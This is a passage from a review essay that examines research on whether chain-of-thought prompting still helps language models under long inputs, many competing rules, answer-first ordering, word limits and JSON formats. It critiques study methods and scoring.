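| Input length in tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Average |
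|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 32,000–96,000 | +9.9 | +5.0 | +9.3 | +5.5 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Over 96,000 | +9.0 | +6.7 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +6.2 | +5.8 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that CoT helps more on longer inputs because finding and combining the information takes more intermediate steps. This fits their finding that CoT did not help when the model only had to find a single fact.

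The increase is less certain than the averages suggest, because the longest group had only 89 questions and one answer changes a model's score by 1.1 points. The groups also contained different questions, which may explain some of the difference. It is more reliable to conclude that CoT still worked on long inputs.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, found much the same on a harder search task, in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words. They tested Llama 3.3 70B with and without CoT on inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. CoT helped at every length, but performance still fell as the inputs grew. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, dropped from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

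The largest comparison of prompts on long documents is LongBench Pro, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, built from 1,500 questions in English and Chinese. The documents range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each question has two prompts. The non-thinking prompt tells the model to output the answer "without any additional content", and the thinking prompt tells it to think step by step first. Only models without built-in reasoning received both. These are some of their scores:

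| Model | Non-thinking prompt | Thinking prompt | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 52.5 | 63.8 | +11.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 50.1 | 55.5 | +5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 51.7 | 56.7 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 49.4 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40.1 | 40.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.7 | 12.6 | −3.1 |

For models with built-in reasoning that can be switched on and off, Chen and colleagues compared the two modes using the same non-thinking prompt. Switching reasoning on raised scores by 8 to 16 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning on long inputs has to come from training, and that conventional models gain very little from a prompt that asks them to think. Their scores only partly support this, since four Qwen3 instruct models gained 9 to 11 points from the prompt alone.

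Different output limits complicate the comparison. Models could write only 1,000 tokens after the non-thinking prompt, but 8,000 or 32,000 after the thinking prompt. The thinking limit was 32,000 for all four Qwen3 models and 8,000 for GPT-4o and the Llama models. This difference can't fully explain why some models gained more than others, because Kimi K2 gained about as much with 32,000 tokens as DeepSeek-V3-0324 did with 8,000. Chen and colleagues don't break the benefit down by input length, so LongBench Pro shows that prompted reasoning can help on long documents, but not whether it helps less there than on short ones.

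### How far padding resembles a system prompt

Many production prompts are shorter than most of the inputs in these experiments. The average agent instruction in Qi and colleagues' collection is about 2,300 tokens long, and the InterviewMate prompt is much shorter. Of the experiments that measured the benefit of CoT, only FLenQA covers this range, and the models it tested are three years old. Still, its results are another reason to doubt that length caused the collapse in Jo's trials, because they show accuracy falling only slightly by around 500 tokens.

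A deployed assistant may still process very long inputs, because the software adds retrieved documents, tool results and earlier messages to the system prompt. The experiments with long documents apply fairly well to these additions, but less well to the developer's instructions. A model can safely ignore a Paul Graham essay used as filler, but it has to work out which rules in a system prompt apply and then follow them.

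The position of the reasoning instruction also differs between these experiments and a system prompt. Levy and colleagues put it at the end of their CoT prompts, and Du and colleagues did the same in the addition task, so it came just before the model's response. In a system prompt, dozens of rules and a user message may follow it.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's experiment suggests that a rule can lower accuracy more when the input is long. They told four models to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text, a common safeguard against invented facts. Averaged over all lengths, this instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on inference questions from 95.8% to 92.1%. At the model's maximum length of 272,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%, although the necessary facts were in the text. The other three models lost almost no accuracy.

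## Do the other rules in the prompt get in the way?

Extra rules often lower a model's accuracy, even when they only ask for things it was already doing. Models also follow a smaller share of their rules as the number of rules grows. So a reasoning method could lose some of its benefit because the model reasons as instructed but makes more mistakes, or because it ignores the instruction to reason. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy directly, although part of it is probably noise. Whether models ignore the instruction to reason has to be inferred, because the studies that add dozens of rules mostly use rules about words and format.

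### Rules the model already satisfied

Some rules make a task harder in an obvious way, such as a ban on a word that the answer needs. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tried to exclude such cases by adding only rules that a model's own correct answer had already satisfied. Their measure, SustainScore, takes four steps:

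1. The model answers a set of tasks, and the researchers keep only those it solves.
2. They derive five rules from each correct answer, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts extract the first two, for example by counting sentences, and another model writes the other three.
3. They add the five rules to the task in random order.
4. The model answers again, and SustainScore is the share of tasks it still solves.

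In symbols, S is the set of tasks the model solved at first, C(x) is the set of rules derived from its answer to task x, M is the model's answer, and J is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not:

SustainScore = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ J(M(x + C(x))), summed over every x in S

A model that the rules did not disturb at all would score 100%. Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on about 2,500 tasks in math, coding and multi-hop question answering, which requires facts from several documents. Every model lost something. These are some of the scores, in percent:

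| Model | Math | Multi-hop questions | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Models that are good at following instructions can still perform worse when the prompt contains other rules. All five models scored between 90% and 94% on IFEval, yet their overall SustainScores differ by up to 26 points.

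The researchers read 50 failures and found two main types. In one, a reasoning error, the model gets the solution itself wrong. For example, one GSM8K problem asks how many crabs three people have in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told, among other things, to write at least 18 sentences and avoid the word "metal". It still reasoned step by step and correctly worked out that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but it then gave the total as 86 instead of 122, apparently leaving out the 36.

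In an output specification error, the solution is right but its form is wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a given name and follow a rule that function or variable names include the word "close". It broke the task's naming requirement by renaming the function, although it could have put the word in a variable name. On math problems, models that answer directly made more reasoning errors, while models that write out a chain of thought more often made output specification errors.

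When Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords in math answers from 1 to 16, SustainScore fell sharply over the first five and then leveled off. Across eight models, SustainScore averaged 84%, and the models included over 94% of the keywords. If the same pattern holds for other kinds of rules, a prompt with 60 rules may not reduce accuracy much more than one with 10.

The researchers also identified, at each point in an answer, the smallest set of tokens that received half of the model's attention. They then divided the rule tokens' share of that set by their share of the whole context. This ratio was higher in failed math answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end. The rules may have distracted the model from the problem, but a model that is already making mistakes might also attend to the rules more, so the finding doesn't establish which came first.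 Jo attributed STAR's collapse in the InterviewMate prompt to competition for attention without measuring it, and these results make that explanation a little more plausible.

### How much of the loss is ordinary variation?

SustainScore can only go down from 100%, because the first step discards every task the model failed. Suppose a model solves a borderline problem in seven of ten slightly different wordings. If it solves the original, it will fail about 30% of the time when the wording changes, whether or not the change adds a rule. Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly repeatable for an identical prompt, but any added text can still change whether the model solves a borderline problem. They report no rerun of the unchanged prompts.

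Their control for length gives a rough estimate of this variation. For six models, they had the math problems reworded to match the length of the versions with rules, without adding any requirements. The models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them, with an average of 94.6%, compared with 89.4% when the prompt contained the rules. Rewording alone therefore accounted for about 5 of the 11 points lost, which is more than the negligible drop the researchers describe. The share varied a lot by model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.4 points with rewording alone and 12.8 with the rules, while GLM-Z1-32B lost 2.1 with rewording alone and 10.1 with the rules.

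The 15 smaller models averaged between 87.5% and 90.4% on math with a single rule, depending on its type, and about 87% with all five. If each rule did separate damage, five should have lowered scores far more than one. This also suggests that much of the loss comes from the first rule added to the prompt, regardless of what the rule is.

SustainScore also leaves out tasks that the model failed at first but would solve with the rules. If a is the original accuracy, s is SustainScore, and g is the share of failed tasks that the model now solves, then:

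accuracy with the rules = a × s + (1 − a) × g

Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally answered 45.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly, so a SustainScore of 85.0% means that it lost 6.8 points of accuracy on questions it had solved. If it also solved 12.3% of the questions it had failed, its overall accuracy would not change, but Qi and colleagues do not report that percentage. On code, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 77.1% to at most 62.1% with the rules, even if it solved every task it had failed before. So the rules do interfere on code, where automated tests also reject correct programs for details such as a changed function name. On math, the interference is probably about half as large as the scores suggest.

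One variation comes close to testing a reasoning instruction among other rules. The researchers told the same six models to think first and then write an answer that met the rules. Five models' scores changed by about 2 points or less, and GLM-Z1-32B's dropped from 89.9% to 77.9%, so the instruction didn't undo the interference. These results don't measure the benefit of CoT, because the models probably wrote out steps for most math problems anyway, and the researchers didn't test the same instruction without the rules.

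### A format rule alongside a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how much a task reduces a model's compliance with a format rule, and how much the rule lowers accuracy on the task. The paper compared following the rule to what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. It tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

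Each prompt began with a writing task and a format rule, for example to put an entire speech in quotation marks. Mittal then added a second task, which was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question from MMLU, one or more GSM8K problems, or an article to summarize. Compliance with the format rule fell by 2–21%, according to Mittal. It fell most for rules about the end of the response. With one math problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points. Models mostly kept following prohibitions, such as avoiding certain words. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every word, but has to retrieve a closing phrase after writing hundreds of tokens about something else.

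Some of these failures may be reasonable interpretations of the prompt. DeepSeek put its speech in quotation marks and then answered the trivia question outside them, which makes sense if the rule applies only to the speech. In 55 of the 187 failures that Mittal read, the model followed the rule in the first task but not in the second. A system prompt makes it clearer that a rule covers the whole response, so such failures may be less common there.

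The effect on accuracy is more relevant to reasoning methods. The most striking result is a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini on GSM8K, but it compares one problem without a format rule to three problems with one. The table includes the fairer comparisons:

| Task | Format rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | No | 88.8% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Trivia question | Yes | 88.9% | 91.5% | 90.7% |
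| MMLU question | No | 82.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| MMLU question | Yes | 76.5% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| One GSM8K problem | No | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One GSM8K problem | Yes | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Three GSM8K problems | Yes | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

With a single math problem, the format rule lowered scores by 3 to 11 points. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, so we don't know how much of the drop to 26.7% comes from the rule. The result is also odd because o4-mini did better with five problems (53.7%) than with three. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 output tokens, which also had to cover o4-mini's hidden reasoning.

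Scoring may explain part of why format rules seem to hurt reasoning but not simple recall in the table. For trivia, the software accepted the right name anywhere in the response, regardless of capitalization. For GSM8K, it took the last number in the response, so a rule that adds text after the answer could cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. For MMLU, it often looked for a capital letter from A to D, which is unreliable when a rule requires all capitals or none.

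Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% with a different prompt, which put the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Mittal attributes much of the gain to the reminder, but this prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one thing to do. A second experiment, with one to five rules, switched only the reminder on and off. The reminder raised the rate of perfect compliance by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Results in individual conditions, which had only 10 prompts each, ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss.

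Repeating the rules themselves may work better than a general reminder. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier test, MMMT-IF, in which users give format requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Restating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. A developer could also repeat a reasoning instruction after the user's message, but none of these experiments tested that.

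### How compliance falls as rules multiply

The best-known test with very large numbers of rules is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, ran on 20 models. The model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, each listed as a separate instruction. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500. The decline took three shapes:

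| Shape | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Almost no errors up to 150 rules or more, then a steeper fall | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Linear | A steady fall | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Exponential | A steep early fall, then a floor at 7–15% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout |

As the number of rules grew, models more often left out a required word instead of using a related form of it. The reports mostly stayed coherent, except those from o3 and o4-mini, which were very short. At 500 rules, o3's report was so short that every third word had to be a keyword.

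These scores are from mid-2025, and newer models do much better. A 2026 rerun of IFScale showed about a tenfold improvement, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post from Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used somewhat more varied rules. Each prompt asked for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. By 80 rules, almost no response from any of the five models satisfied every rule:

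| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Implied compliance per rule, at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.3% |

The last column is an estimate that helps to interpret the others. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, independently of the rest, then:

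P(all rules followed) = p^N

For Claude Sonnet 5 at 40 rules, this gives p = 0.238^(1/40), or about 0.965. The model followed all 40 rules less than a quarter of the time, but it dropped any particular rule only about 3.5% of the time. Vasileva (2026) also notes in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that the product of many numbers slightly below 1 approaches zero even when the rules do not interfere with each other. A developer who wants to know whether a model will still follow one specific instruction should look at the rate per rule. For Claude Sonnet 5, the implied rate falls from 99.4% at 10 rules to 96.5% at 40, much more slowly than the share of perfect responses.

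Kutomanov used the rate per rule to define instruction capacity, the largest number of rules a model can be given and still apply correctly a given share of the time. The rules were all equally simple and independent, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Capacity therefore depends on how often the model has to apply the rules, even when they are very simple.

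Rules of different kinds can cause much larger losses, because some of them conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 on format, length, wording, structure, reasoning sections and content. The models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some combinations were impossible, such as valid JSON with any of nine other rules. But about 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied also failed much more often together than separately. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs but its compliance fell the most, so the number of rules also matters for some models.

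Most rules in a production prompt apply only to some requests. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) came closest to this situation in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*. They took 3,200 items from the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents, had a model rewrite most of them as rules that a program could check, and put up to 3,200 of them in the system prompt. Only some of the rules were relevant to each writing task. With 40 rules in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 27% of the relevant ones and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91%. With all 3,200, both models followed 5% of the same relevant rules.

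The full set was well over 100,000 tokens long, so length increased along with the number of rules. For prompts of ordinary size, the difference between the models matters more. Testing a prompt on Sonnet would mislead a developer about how Haiku would handle it. Liu and colleagues also cite two studies of real configuration files that found no drop in compliance as the files grew, within the small range of sizes tested.

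### Does the position of a rule matter?

A rule's position in the list matters for some models, but in no consistent direction. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. The ratio was close to 1 when there were few rules, peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, and mostly returned to between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300. Models favored early rules most when they were beginning to struggle. This suggests that putting a rule first gives little advantage in a prompt of typical production size.

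Studies with fewer rules disagree about how a rule's position affects compliance. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent link in lists of ten rules, and models followed rules in the middle no less often than the rest. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later rules more often, but Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not. Even models from one family can differ. In work that Kutomanov reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 favored words early in a list, while the 7-billion-parameter version favored late ones.

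The order of the whole set of rules can matter too. When Anand and Chattaraj grouped the same 20 rules by category, the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 63% to 50%, while the shares for the other two models barely changed. Qi and colleagues found that the effect of placement on task accuracy also varied by model. Putting the rules before the math problem instead of after it lowered SustainScore by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and raised it by 3.5 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B.

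Eliav tested whether models follow more rules when the rules are in the system prompt or in the user's message. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and showed no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5. So putting the same rules in the system prompt can help one model and hinder another.

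With 80 rules, Gemini's compliance rate was also 15 points lower when the rules were in a table than when they were in plain lines. Some of its responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. In those cases, the model apparently reasoned at length about the rules instead of the task.

### From word rules to an instruction to reason

None of these studies tests whether "reason step by step" is the rule that a model drops. They mostly count required words and format features, since a program can check those. Applying their results to a reasoning method takes an extra assumption, which a simple formula can make explicit. Suppose a model follows the reasoning instruction with probability f, gains the same benefit whenever it does, and gains nothing when it doesn't. Then, as far as dropped instructions are concerned:

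retained benefit = f(long) ÷ f(short)

If the instruction behaved like an average rule in Eliav's essays, f would be around 95% with 40 rules, and a method would keep about 95% of its benefit. If it behaved like an average rule in Anand and Chattaraj's sets of 20, the method would keep about 63% of its benefit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% with GPT-5-mini. The benefit kept therefore depends far more on the model and on whether the rules conflict than on the number of rules.

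An instruction to reason may differ from the average rule. Following it takes many more words than including a required keyword, so it is more likely to clash with other rules, particularly those that limit length or fix a format. But dropping the instruction would make little difference for models that write out steps anyway.

The closest thing to a direct test uses a rule from Anand and Chattaraj's set that requires a section headed "Reasoning" before the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed this rule and a rule to stay under 50 words when each was given alone. With both rules in the prompt, it followed both in only 40% of trials. The joint rate doesn't show which rule the model broke in the other trials. The checker also looked only for the heading, so a response could pass with a meaningless sentence under the heading, or fail because it reasoned well but left the heading out.

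The score with STAR fell from 20 correct answers out of 20 to none, which is too large a drop to explain by the model missing a few percent of its instructions because there were so many. If other rules caused the drop, they more likely conflicted with STAR or changed how the model understood the question.

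## What happens when the prompt asks for the answer first, a short answer or a fixed format?

Chain-of-thought can lose most of its benefit when the prompt requires the answer before the reasoning or a format with no room for steps. Word limits and JSON formats usually do less harm, as long as the model can still write the steps it needs before it answers. The main exception is some smaller models, which lose a lot of accuracy when they have to reason inside a complex format.

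### Why steps after the answer come too late

Suppose a developer wants an answer and an explanation in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. The question is the earlier one about a shelf of 18 jars, from which a clerk sells 7 before adding 2 boxes of 6. These two invented outputs have the same fields in opposite orders:

```
{"answer": 30, "reasoning": "18 - 7 = 11. 2 x 6 = 12. 11 + 12 = 23."}
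{"reasoning": "18 - 7 = 11. 2 x 6 = 12. 11 + 12 = 23.", "answer": 23}
```

If q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the probability of each output is:

answer first: p(a | q) × p(r | q, a)

reasoning first: p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

In the first order, the factor for the answer does not contain r, so the steps cannot affect the answer. In the second order, the model has already written 23 when it reaches the "answer" field, so it only has to copy the number.

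The model can still correct itself after answering, as it did in Jo's transcript that opened with "Short answer: Walk." But software that reads only the "answer" field would record 30.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning before answering with answering first. It used 1,000 problems in which the model must find the values of three or four variables in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and compute a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. The study didn't test the model without reasoning, so the exact benefit of reasoning after the answer is unknown, but the 62-point drop suggests it is small at best.

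This is better evidence for Jo's explanation than the study Jo relies on most. Jo's paper on the March trials, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), cites that study's finding that accuracy drops by over 30% when premises appear in an unnatural order. The finding concerns the order of facts in the question, not the order of the model's output.

Order matters less when the task requires little working out, because an answer-first rule removes no benefit if writing out steps doesn't help. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had models label claims and questions using evidence from documents. GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it gave the label before the explanation, and the order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. On visual questions, *PRISM-Bench* (2025) found that reasoning first, compared with giving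 only the answer, raised one model's average by almost 9 points and lowered another's by about 4.

### Models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model can fill in reasoning near the end of a response before it fixes an answer at the beginning. It starts with a row of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats.

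In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer had to appear first. The model settled on answers to simple sums after about 10 of its 256 steps, but on the answer to the hardest formula only after about 203. When the researchers forced it to fill positions from left to right, putting the answer first lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. This loss is larger but still much smaller than Qwen's, so the order in which the models fill positions explains only part of the difference between them.

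The reverse can also happen, with a diffusion model fixing an answer before the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a token committed once it is visible and the model never masks it again. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, they compared a prompt that only allowed reasoning with one that added "Let's think step by step":

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
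|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any position may commit | 76.9% | 74.3% |
| Answer committed before the reasoning | 15.9% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy, only positions near the left edge may commit | 82.5% | 83.2% |

The chain-of-thought instruction lowered accuracy slightly when the model was free to commit to its answer early. To test whether early commitment was the cause, Yeom and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions with a reserved position for the answer. They blocked the model from filling that position until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would have committed to at about the same time. Accuracy was higher with the answer blocked than with the reasoning token blocked, by 2.5 and 2.2 points for two LLaDA models and 13.9 points for Dream-7B.

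This is good evidence that committing to an answer early can itself cause errors. The effect may differ in size in ordinary text, because the models committed to answers much earlier when the answer had a reserved position. Models that write from left to right commit to each token as they write it, so an answer-first rule always makes them commit early unless they reason before the visible reply.

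### How much a fixed format costs

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text, a prompt that requested JSON with set fields, and JSON mode, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. Last Letter is a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
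|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

The near-zero scores on Last Letter probably came mainly from the order of the fields rather than from JSON itself. Every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered directly and explained afterwards.

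Some of the other losses also have simpler explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K dropped from 86.5% to 23.4% with JSON, but 60% of those outputs had parsing errors. But JSON mode helped on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, where Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 41.6% to 84.9%.

Kurt disputed the study in *Say What You Mean*, writing on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-output software. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), agreed that poor prompts and unfair comparisons explained most of the Llama results, but still found that structured output can lower accuracy.

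Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Enforcement usually means constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that the request did more damage, lowering the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcement. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three other models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

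Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison. In their proof, the reasoning is already written and the correct answer a* fits the format. Z is the product, over the tokens of a*, of the probability that the model gives to all permitted tokens at that point. Then:

p(a* with enforcement) = p(a* without enforcement) ÷ Z, where 0 < Z ≤ 1

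Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking invalid tokens can only make the correct answer more likely. The proof does not apply when the format also changes the reasoning, which is the case that matters for chain-of-thought. In their experiments, models often did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and then produced JSON.

### Why the same format hurts some models more

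Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a JSON format that asked for the known values, the approach and the checked steps as well as the final answer. The comparison included a long prose prompt that asked for the same content without JSON. These are the results, in percent, on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH set:

| Model | Short CoT prompt | Long prose prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
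| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet lost almost no accuracy when it reasoned in JSON. Much of Haiku's loss came from responses cut off by the output limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when the limit was four times as high, which Fan attributes to the difficulty of reasoning and formatting at once. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

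Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same Haiku model on competition math, so Fan's long schema and output limit probably matter more than JSON itself. Stronger models may still lose a little on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME math competition, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

Accuracy fell most when the model had to answer through a tool call, a setting that many agents use. In Fan's test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 10% with a forced tool call, compared with 60% for ordinary CoT. The model filled in the tool's fields without writing any reasoning first. When the tool was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%.

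### Reasoning freely before the format applies

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why a format that allows only the final answer limits what a model can compute. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model must decide in a single step. Its number of layers is fixed, so it can solve only problems that shallow circuits of a class called TC⁰ can solve. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is beyond that class, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. A suitably built model can solve such problems if it can write enough intermediate steps. The proof covers only formats with a finite set of possible outputs, so it does not apply to JSON with an open-ended reasoning field.

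Their method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a start marker such as "<<". The software then enforces the format until the end marker ">>", after which the model can write freely again. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, whose word problems use variables instead of numbers and require a formula as the answer. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent:

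| Model | Free text, no CoT | Formula only, enforced | Free text with CoT | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Across all nine models, CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than the formula-only format. It also scored 2 to 10 points higher than free text with CoT, partly because fewer of its formulas were invalid. A strict format can therefore preserve the full benefit of CoT if it applies only to the answer.

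CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A developer can get much of the same effect with a prompt. Fan had models reason in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON, which recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by moving the formatting to a second call.

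### Format rules with and without visible steps

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vats, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o 28,000 school-level math problems. It solved 28.83% with a prompt full of format rules and 39.02% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The researchers conclude that extensive format rules interfere with reasoning.

The prompts suggest a different interpretation. Both contain nearly the same seven format rules, such as giving fractions instead of decimals. The main difference is that the first prompt tells the model to return only the final answer, without intermediate steps. The 10-point gap is therefore closer to a measure of how much CoT helps in a prompt with many format rules, and it shows that CoT can still help substantially under such rules.

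The true benefit of CoT may be larger. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 0% on all four sets of true-or-false problems, where guessing would give about 50%. This suggests a scoring error. Excluding those four sets, the scores are about 42% with CoT and 27% without it.

Vats and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on six types of problem. Average accuracy was about 16% with no reasoning, 50% with brief reasoning and 53% with full reasoning. Brief reasoning kept more than 90% of the gain from full reasoning, which suggests that asking for brevity does much less harm than banning reasoning steps.

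### When a word limit raises accuracy

A word limit can even make large models more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven models then answered these problems again, with a limit of 50 words for math and 10 for reading comprehension. The limit raised the four larger models' accuracy by 26.3 points, from about 40% to 66%, and lowered the three smaller models' accuracy by 3.1 points. Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

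The selection of problems probably exaggerates the gain. Large models had done badly on these 115 problems with the original prompt, so almost any change of wording might have corrected some answers. SustainScore has the opposite bias, because it starts from problems the model solved. Hakim did not test the word limits on the other 1,370 problems. If the limits had no effect there, the gain over the whole set would be only about 2 points.

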